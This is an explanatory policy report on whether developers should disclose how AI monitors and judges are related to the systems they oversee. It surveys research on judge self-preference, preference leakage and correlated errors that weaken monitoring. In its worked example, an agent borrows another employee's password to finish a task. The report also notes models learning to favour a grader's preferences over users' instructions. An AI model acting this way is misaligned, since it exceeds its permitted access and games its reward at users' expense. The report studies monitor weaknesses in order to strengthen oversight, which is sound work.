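# Should oversight rules require disclosure of how AI monitors are related to the systems they monitor?

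## AI monitors and the ways they can be related to the systems they watch

An AI monitor is an AI model that reviews the actions, outputs or reasoning of another AI system for signs of harm or misconduct. Developers use monitors because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands and writing code) now produce far more work than people could read. Using a language model as a monitor is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models.

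An AI monitor and the system it watches often come from the same company. Both may also have started as the same model, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. As in other kinds of inspection, an inspector who is close to the inspected party may be lenient or may miss the same things. Rules could require developers, and the people who test their models, to report such relations. Judging that idea requires knowing what monitors do, how two models come to be related, and how much companies already disclose.

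### Three jobs for AI models in oversight

One job of AI monitors is to watch AI agents at work. AI companies now let agents do internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that companies watch these agents because a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developer intended) could use its access to do damage, for example by sabotaging research into the risks of AI.

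AI models also grade answers in evaluations. A test may put thousands of questions to a new model, and an answer key cannot settle whether a free-text reply is helpful or safe. Evaluators, who may work inside or outside the company that made the model, therefore often pass the replies to a judge, an AI model that scores or ranks them. OpenAI used automatic labelling of this general kind when it checked GPT-5.4 Thinking before release. It took conversations representative of recent traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply for each conversation, and then "automatically labeled relevant properties" of the new replies.

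Then there is training itself, where AI models label data and hand out rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader can be another AI model, and its preferences can leave a mark on the model it trains. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models came to favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions more and more as training went on. (Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.)

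Mistakes have different consequences in each job. A judge that marks too generously inflates a score, a monitor that misses a harmful action leaves it unreviewed by a human, and a grader's mistake gets trained into the model. The tasks also differ, since a judge mostly rates quality, while a monitor looks for misconduct that may appear only once in many thousands of transcripts. Evidence that judges are lenient toward related models is therefore only indirect evidence about monitors.

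One company may well test, monitor and audit its models at the same time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing (deliberately searching a model for bad behaviour). A developer could in principle use a single model as judge, grader and monitor.

### From an agent's action to a human reviewer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a training job that keeps crashing. The agent writes out some reasoning and issues a command. A computer runs the command and returns the result, which the agent uses to pick its next step. After a few hundred steps, the job works. But around step 140, the agent lacked permission to open a file, found another employee's password in a settings folder, and used it without being asked to.

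The company's software keeps a transcript of every step. A monitor receives the transcript along with written instructions on what counts as suspicious. As Taylor and colleagues describe, it can review the agent's commands and their results, the agent's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), or both, before giving a verdict. In the research summarised in Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, the monitor scores the whole transcript for severity from 1 to 10. If the company has set its threshold at 7 and the monitor gives the transcript an 8 because of the borrowed password, the transcript is flagged.

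GovAI notes that a transcript flagged by a monitor in Anthropic's system may never reach a person, because later filters can discard it. Human reviewers read the remaining transcripts, decide whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a process with more steps, in which four automated layers precede the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Activation probes are small classifiers that work on the numbers inside the monitored system while it runs, so a probe depends on that system more closely than any separate model could.

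GovAI calls all this offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted. Other monitors act before the agent does. For example, Anthropic's "auto mode", which Apollo Research tested in a pilot, decides whether an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may take its next action.

The chance that an offline system catches a given harmful action is a product of several chances:

P(caught) = c × f × s × h

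Here c is the chance that a monitor reviews the transcript, f the chance that the monitor then flags it, s the chance that the flag survives later filters, and h the chance that a human reviewer recognises the problem. With invented but fairly high values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.62, so more than a third of harmful actions would get through. A relation between monitor and agent could lower f. It could also lower s if the later filters are AI models. A system with several automated layers may contain several models, each with its own relation to the agent, so a reporting form with space for only one monitor would miss most of these relations.

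### How developers make models, and how two models become related

A model's lineage is the record of what went into it at each step of development: its base model, its training data, any teacher models and any models its developer merged.

Nearly every large language model starts with pretraining. A developer trains a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions reliably. Pretraining is expensive, so developers reuse base models as often as they can.

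Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as sample conversations, expert solutions or tasks with rewards. A developer can fine-tune the same base model into a chat assistant, a coding agent and a monitor. The three will behave differently but share much of what they learned in pretraining.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a great many prompts and the student learns to reproduce the answers. A developer who can also see how likely the teacher considers each possible next token can train the student on those probabilities, by minimising

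L = −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y)

where p_T(y) is the teacher's probability for token y, p_S(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. For a given teacher, L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore picks up the teacher's second and third choices as well as its first.

Merging combines finished models without further training, usually by averaging their weights: θ_new = aθ_A + (1 − a)θ_B, where a is between 0 and 1. The two models must have the same internal layout, and merging tends to work best when both came from the same base model.

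Developers mix these steps, which complicates how models are related. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released small models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on text from its own R1 model. If someone used the Llama version to monitor an agent running on R1, the monitor would have been trained on text from the model it was checking, even though the two started from different base models.

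The main ways in which a monitor can be related to the system it watches are these:

| Relation | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The developer gives one model two sets of instructions | A second copy of the agent's model reviews the agent's transcript |
| Same base model | The developer fine-tunes one base model twice | A coding agent and its monitor share their pretraining |
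| Teacher and student | One model trains on the other's outputs | A small, cheap monitor learned from the large model it now watches |
| Two students of one teacher | Both models train on a third model's outputs | An agent and a monitor from different companies learned from the same public model |
| Same family | One developer builds several models with a common design and much of the same data | The small model in a product line reviews the large one |
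| Overlapping data | Two developers train on the same text | Both models learned from the same web pages |

A pair of models can fit several rows at once. For example, a small monitor from the agent's own family may also be the agent's student. Some rows are more informative than others. Nearly all developers train on public web text, so almost any two large models overlap in their data, and a bare "yes" in the last row would reveal almost nothing. Some relations are also unrecorded. The web now holds a lot of text written by AI models, and a developer who collects it trains, to some small degree, on the output of other companies' models without choosing any of them as a teacher.

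Lineage also differs from functional similarity, which is how often two models give the same answers, especially the same wrong ones. Two models with no common ancestor can make the same mistakes, and close relatives can behave differently after heavy fine-tuning. The risk that a monitor will overlook its agent's mistakes comes from functional similarity, whatever its source. Lineage is a proxy for that similarity, and a company can often document it from its own records, while measuring similarity takes an experiment.

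### What developers say about the monitors they use

The most direct public statement about which of these relations real monitors have dates from November 2026. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that monitors are "often built from the developers' own internal models" and are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn is in a good position to know, as chief executive of Apollo Research, which has tested Anthropic's auto mode and arranged for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. Hobbhahn also has a stake in the subject, since Apollo Research is developing its own monitoring tool and argues for giving outside evaluators more access. The claim still seems believable, because developers already have their own models to hand.

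However, "built from" could describe a copy of the agent's model with different instructions, a separate fine-tune of the same base model, or a smaller model from the same family. The statement also includes no count or company names. It supports the view that close relations are common, but it can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

Companies publish little that would fill the gap. GovAI examined disclosures about offline monitoring and knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only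 the obvious cases. GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge from these disclosures how well either system works overall.

The count of two is probably out of date, because AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 and documents from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of developers reporting tests of their monitors.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks the system sends to human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time detection takes. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The reported figures correspond roughly to the terms in the product above, and they would measure how well a system performs on the attacks in the test. None of the five recommendations covers which model does the monitoring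 or what went into it. That omission is defensible, because a monitor's lineage may not matter much if the company can show that the monitor catches nearly everything. The case for reporting lineage is stronger where the test attacks may not resemble real ones, because a good score is then weaker evidence that the monitor would catch real attacks.

The natural place to disclose such information is the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, already has chapters on training data, internal deployment and safeguards. The wording would matter, because "automatically labeled", the phrase OpenAI used for the GPT-5.4 test, could mean labelled by the new model itself, an older related model or an unrelated classifier.

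### Reporting a relation and forbidding one

The policy question is whether a developer or evaluator that relies on an AI monitor or judge to support a safety claim should have to file a lineage report, a statement of how that model is related to the system under review. A rule would have to settle who files the report, which relations it covers and who can read it. The report would not have to be public. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators with employee-like access examine companies' internal agent monitoring, and these evaluators could see details that a company would never publish.

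A duty to report is much weaker than a ban. Medical journals generally ask authors to declare who funded their work but still publish it. US audit rules go further and bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. A lineage report is like the journals' approach because the developer may keep its related monitor as long as it discloses the relationship.

Developers have decent reasons to keep a monitor related to the system it watches. A developer's own model may be the only one capable enough to follow what its best agent is doing. Transcripts of internal work are full of trade secrets, which few companies would want to send to a competitor's model. Banning related monitors could therefore leave an agent with a weaker monitor, which might well miss more than a related one.

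Supporters of a reporting duty can accept all of that and still argue that a regulator or evaluator who knows a monitor is closely related to the system it watches can ask for extra checks, such as a second opinion from an unrelated model or more human review. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test six claims, one of which is that "the monitors are trusted", and it is hard to see how anyone could test that without knowing where the monitors came from.

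Sceptics can reply that a disclosure requirement may in effect ban related monitors. If "same base model" looks bad on a form, a company may switch to an unrelated monitor that does the job worse. Whether that switch is a mistake depends on how much harm the relation does. AI judges can favour answers from related models, but the size of this effect varies, and a duty that made sense for a large and consistent effect could be a waste of effort for a small one.

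## How much AI judges favour their relatives

AI judges often give high marks to related models, but that alone doesn't show bias, because the related model may write better answers. Suppose a Qwen judge compares Qwen's answers with those of three other model families and picks Qwen 62% of the time. If Qwen is the strongest of the four, the judge could be fair. Studies have to account for differences in answer quality before they can measure self-preference (a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants) or family preference (the same tendency towards other models in the judge's family).

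The most direct solution is to have people rate the same answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. They predicted each judge's score from the human score, plus one term for the judge's own answers and another for its relatives' answers. A positive term means the judge adds points that the human ratings don't justify. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet added points to their own answers and to those from their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Newer models have since replaced all nine, and human ratings are expensive, so most later studies use a cheaper method.

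### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

The cheaper method is to show the same answers to several judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the four families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so any bias in the results is family preference.

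Let P(j, c) be the average support that the judge from family j gives to answers from family c, where 0.5 means that those answers win half the time. The obvious way to measure favouritism compares a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three:

row-wise score = P(f, f) − ⅓ Σ P(f, c), summed over the other families c

By this measure Qwen looks very biased, at 0.160, and Yi looks unbiased, at −0.004. But the scores almost perfectly track how good each family's answers are, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so the formula mostly measures the quality of the answers. The corrected formula keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

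column-wise score = P(f, f) − ⅓ Σ P(j, f), summed over the other judges j

Favouritism is measured as how much more support a model family's answers get from that family's own judge than from the other three judges. Strong answers get more support from both the family's own judge and the others, so overall quality cancels out.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (percentage points) |
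|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |

All four lifts are positive, and Yi and Qwen have the same lift. The small mismatch in the Llama row is due to rounding.

The average lift is 6.7 points. To give a rough sense of scale, Awuni and colleagues looked at the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard that relies on an AI judge. Eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7 points. The lift and the gaps don't measure quite the same thing, but a bias of this size could plausibly reorder models that are close together. It would matter much less in a comparison between a good model and a bad one.

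Swapping judges can't rule out that the Qwen judge is right where the others are wrong, perhaps because it follows an argument in a Qwen answer that they miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore had two researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The two agreed on 266 pairs. If the judges were picking up on real quality, adding the human verdicts to the statistical model should have shrunk the same-family effect. Instead, the coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382. This is good but incomplete evidence against that explanation, since researchers who disagreed on a third of the pairs could also have missed small differences in quality.

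Awuni and colleagues found a larger problem in the same experiment, unrelated to lineage. When they swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time, and the Gemma judge did so 79% of the time. The researchers counted these reversals as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs. Disclosing a judge's lineage would not reveal this sensitivity to order.

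### Preference leakage

A judge can also be related to a model through that model's training data. Suppose a startup fine-tunes a small model on answers from GPT-4o and then uses GPT-4o to grade it. GPT-4o may favour the small model because that model has learned to write like it, even though the two come from different companies and have different base models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and studied three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: same model, same family, and inheritance (their term for fine-tuning one model from the other or training it on the other's outputs).

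In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They then compared students of the same base model but different teachers, using the teachers as judges. Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and A(i) for the average of the two win rates that this student receives from judges i and j. The leakage score for a pair of teachers is

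PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (WR(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

Like the column-wise score, it compares different judges on the same student. If each teacher gave its own student a win rate of 62% and the other teacher gave that student 38%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 12/50, or 24%. A score of 24% therefore means the two judges disagree substantially.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score depended on the relation:

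| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance rows, the judge graded a new student trained on data written by the judge's student. Most of the bias remained, even though the judge was two steps away from that model. This suggests that training on a model's outputs matters more than sharing a brand name with it, so a disclosure form that covered only model families would miss the stronger relation.

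But the gradient comes from just one pair of teachers and one small base model, Mistral 7B. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and weaker than the others, so their low score could be due partly to worse judging and not only to their more distant relationship.

One pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage. Their score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, while the other pairs scored between 16% and 28%. Li and colleagues don't explain the exception. It may arise because the formula only compares two judges with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rate the same kind of writing highly, each could favour both students equally, and the score would be near zero even though an unrelated judge would disagree with both of them.

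The score also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. Fine-tuning directly on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score, learning from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and seeing a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt gave a slightly negative score. Smaller students tended to score higher. The largest numbers therefore describe an extreme case, in which a small model learns to follow instructions entirely from one teacher. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose steadily with the teacher's share of the data, and saw no threshold below which it vanished. Developers who mix data from several sources should see less leakage, but not necessarily none.

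There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues found that three versions of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to establish much, and people and AI judges could disagree for reasons other than favouritism. Li and colleagues note that a larger study would be difficult because few teacher–student pairs are publicly documented. This is an argument for disclosure, since nobody can estimate the size of the problem in practice without knowing which models were trained on whose outputs.

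Judges of image captions show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, favoured two of its successors. One reuses a component of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, and the other builds on resources derived from that successor. Four models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other, in 9 of 12 pairings. One of them, Molmo, comes from a different developer, and its name doesn't reveal the connection. However, a few positive pairings would turn up by chance, and most of the twelve models are small or old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but nobody outside the two companies can say whether shared training data explains it.

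Developers who know about a relation can work around it. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a search-ranking system that learns from one judge and reserves a different judge for the final evaluation. This helps only if the two judges are unrelated, so the developer has to know whether they are.

### Judges that mark their relatives down

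Not every judge is kind to its relatives. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that work through a checklist and decide whether an answer meets each item. One might expect a checklist to leave little room for favouritism, particularly where a computer program can verify the right verdict. Pombal and colleagues used two such tests, one on writing code that works and one on following simple instructions, such as using no commas. They counted how often each judge passed an item that the answer had in fact failed, and calculated

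family ratio = (rate of wrong passes for relatives) / (rate of wrong passes for unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means no family preference. On the coding test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 11.9 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had 9.0. The two Claude judges had ratios of about 1.6 and 1.7, and Gemma 12B's was slightly below 1. On the instruction test, most ratios were close to 1. Despite its high ratio on the coding test, GPT-5 reached the correct verdict on 97% of the items, so its wrong passes were rare. A ratio between two small rates can be very large without changing many verdicts.

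The third test, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and includes subjective items such as tone. The two Llama judges (family ratios of 0.78 and 0.72) and the two Claude judges (0.91 and 0.89) were harsher on their relatives than on unrelated models. GPT-5 was still lenient towards its relatives, at 1.37. This test had no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five AI judges as the reference. The vote included a judge from every family, which probably hides some of the bias.

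Two smaller analyses also provide evidence against a general rule that judges favour their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave its family a win rate 2.8 points lower. Like the column-wise score, this comparison keeps the candidates fixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable family preference for Qwen3, Llama or Sarvam models after subtracting human scores and the scores of judges from other families. With only 405 items, the analysis could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as strong as GPT-5's on code.

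Qwen judges favoured their family in one study, marked it down in another and showed no preference in a third. The studies used different Qwen versions, tasks and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Learning from a lineage report that a judge and a model are related is a reason to check for bias, but it isn't enough to predict the bias's size or even its direction. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct for it by subtracting five points from every related model's score. Rescoring a sample of the answers with unrelated judges would give a better estimate, and lineage information would help the evaluator choose those judges.

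### Results on newer models

Most of the judges above are small, old or both. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested models much closer to today's best, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models, two from each of four families, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The bias for one answer is

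bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

All eight models placed their own answers closer to the top than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was about half as large in simulated conversations between doctors and patients.

To measure family preference, Ansari and colleagues compared the two judges in a family with the six judges outside it. The family's judges ranked its answers an average of 1.27 places higher. They note that this figure includes self-preference, because one of the two judges is always the model that wrote the answer. Self-preference alone does not seem to explain the whole gap, because the family average would have been only about 0.6 places if the other judge had treated the answer as an outsider would. Related models therefore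 seem to share much of the preference.

The same judge can appear to favour its own answers when measured by ranks but not when measured by scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can rank its own answer first and still give it fewer points than a generous judge would. Readers told that a judge "shows no bias towards its family" therefore need to know which measure the test used.

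It is also unclear whether the judges in this study were wrong. The comparison keeps each answer fixed, so a model gets no credit for writing better answers in general. But physicians have not finished the reviews that could show whether a model was right to rate its own answer higher than the other judges did.

*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, comes closer to safety work. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was acceptable. With adjustments for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed, the judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. A judge's own responses were counted as part of its family, so this result could also be mostly self-preference. It still shows leniency in recent models on a question of harm, whereas most of the other studies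 measure quality.

### Familiar text as an explanation

One explanation for these results is that judges prefer text they can easily predict. Researchers can measure how predictable a text is from the probabilities the judge assigns to its tokens. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, so a typical token in a relative's answer was about twice as probable.

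When Awuni and colleagues then added this familiarity to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Being from the judge's family had raised an answer's odds by about 35%, but with familiarity included it raised them by about 12%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because clear writing, for example, could make an answer both easier to predict and better. Coefficients in this type of model can also shift for technical reasons when researchers add a variable. An experiment that changed how predictable the answers were without changing their quality would be more convincing.

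There is also some evidence against the familiarity explanation. Pombal and colleagues examined the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the preference should have disappeared within this group. But on the coding test, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own work as that of unrelated models. On HealthBench the ratio was only 1.03, which fits the explanation much better. The analysis covers only open models and measures self-preference, not family preference.

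Style seems to be part of what makes text familiar. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. Removing the original style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the students of GPT and Gemini, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The reductions were smaller for the students of Llama and Gemini.

Judges don't seem to need to know who wrote an answer to favour it. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The answers did contain recognisable traces of the teacher, though, because a small classifier trained to tell three students apart succeeded 82% of the time. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, and the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. On this evidence, hiding the names does very little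 to reduce the bias.

A judge's own answers may be different. Pombal and colleagues asked judges to guess whether they had written each piece of code. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly recognised its own code and 0.72 when it didn't. Recognition and familiarity may go together, since a judge could recognise its own code because the code is so predictable.

If familiarity does explain most of family preference, an evaluator who can see the judge's token probabilities could measure the risk directly and would have less need for a lineage report. But companies often don't give outsiders those probabilities, and the remaining 0.116 in the Awuni experiment was still statistically significant.

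### Could the bias be an artefact?

The most serious challenge to this research is that a judge may pick its own wrong answers because it can't tell which answer is right. A typical study of self-preference finds questions that a judge got wrong, shows the judge its answer next to a better one, and counts how often it votes for its own. But a judge that couldn't solve the problem might often vote for the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

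Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Self-preference is the difference between the two voting rates:

self-preference = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

They repeated four earlier experiments in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On one test of following instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B had voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time. Subtracting the control left 4.9 percentage points. Overall, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges were harder on their own wrong answers than on those of others.

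This is a strong result, and it means large figures from older studies without such a control deserve little trust. But even after the correction, Llama 3.3 70B had a self-preference of 23 points and Qwen 2.5 72B had 19 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Larger models generally kept more of their bias than smaller ones. Most of the models tested are small or old by current standards, so if the trend with size continues, current models could have more of this bias than the average figure suggests.

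Roytburg and colleagues studied only self-preference, so whether their criticism applies to family preference depends on each study's design. It applies most clearly to the coding results of Pombal and colleagues, who also kept the judge fixed and counted its mistakes. They anticipated the problem and compared answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-oss-120B's self-preference ratio then fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so much of the original 6.0 may well have been an artefact. GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest. In a test closer to the Roytburg control, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on HealthBench items that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to wrongly credit itself.

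Studies that swap judges are less exposed, because every judge sees the same answers to the same questions. But an unskilled judge can still distort their results. A judge that guesses gives every family a support of about 0.5, which overrates a weak family. Yi wrote the weakest answers in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, and its support of 0.497 from its own judge is about what guessing would produce, so some of Yi's lift could come from its judge's lack of skill rather than bias. Guessing doesn't explain Gemma's support of 0.543 from its own judge. Gemma's answers were also below average, so guessing would have raised its support to 0.5 at most.

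## Shared mistakes and inherited traits

A monitor can judge a related agent without favouritism and still be a poor check on it, because the two may miss the same problems. The agent that used another employee's password to finish a repair may have had no training that marked this as wrong. In that case, a monitor fine-tuned from the same base model might pass the transcript as routine. Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. They matter for oversight because a monitor is useful only if it catches the agent's mistakes.

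### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two models agree is a bad way to find shared mistakes, since two good models agree most of the time simply by being right. Suppose an agent and its monitor answer the same yes-or-no questions about which actions are allowed, and each is right on 90% of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would be right or wrong together 82% of the time. Chance-adjusted agreement measures how far the real figure exceeds this baseline:

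k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies a₁ and a₂. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models are always both right or both wrong.

Now suppose the agent and monitor are right or wrong together on 91% of the questions. The score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. On the other 9% of questions exactly one model is wrong, the agent on 4.5% and the monitor on 4.5%. Each model is wrong on 10% in total, so both are wrong on 5.5%, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent. The monitor is therefore also wrong on 55% of the questions the agent gets wrong, and it catches 45% of the agent's mistakes instead of 90%. A test that reported only the monitor's overall accuracy would not show this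 drop, because that accuracy hasn't changed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score in two ways. The simple version counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident they are, so a model that splits 51 to 49 between two options looks the same as one that splits 99 to 1. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has the same form but different ingredients for multiple-choice questions:

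c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the answer options o

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

The first line is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. In the second line, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and the last factor is the chance that two wrong answers are the same.

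The 90% example illustrates the first refinement. With four options per question and fully confident models, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.813. If the models always chose the same option when both were wrong, CAPA would be 0.52. If their wrong options matched only a third of the time, as random picks would, CAPA would be 0.32. Whether wrong answers match matters more for a judge that marks exam answers than for a monitor that only decides whether to flag a transcript, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

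### Why similar models get higher marks

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher marks to models that resemble them in this sense. They put 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark, to 39 models, once with answer options and once without. They calculated CAPA scores from the answers with options. Nine judges marked the answers written without options as right or wrong, with no answer key. On average, the share of a model's answers that a judge marked right had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's similarity to that judge.

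Much of the 0.84 probably reflects accuracy, since a strong model tends to resemble a strong judge and also deserves high marks. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation remained but was much weaker, ranging from 0.35 for the Llama 3.3 70B judge to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma judges. Squaring these figures shows that similarity was associated with about 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in marks. Goel and colleagues also point out that their finding is only a correlation. Proving that similarity raises marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

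Shared errors would produce this pattern even in a judge with no bias toward familiar writing. If a judge has learned the wrong date for a treaty, say 1848, it will mark "1848" as right in any answer, and a similar model is more likely to give that date. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated this mechanism by using each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own company or with its own architecture. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. Part of the apparent family preference could therefore be shared error, which instructing a judge to be impartial would not correct.

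### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that these problems grew as models improved. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, so that fine-tuned copies wouldn't distort the result. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

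Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion more simply, by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

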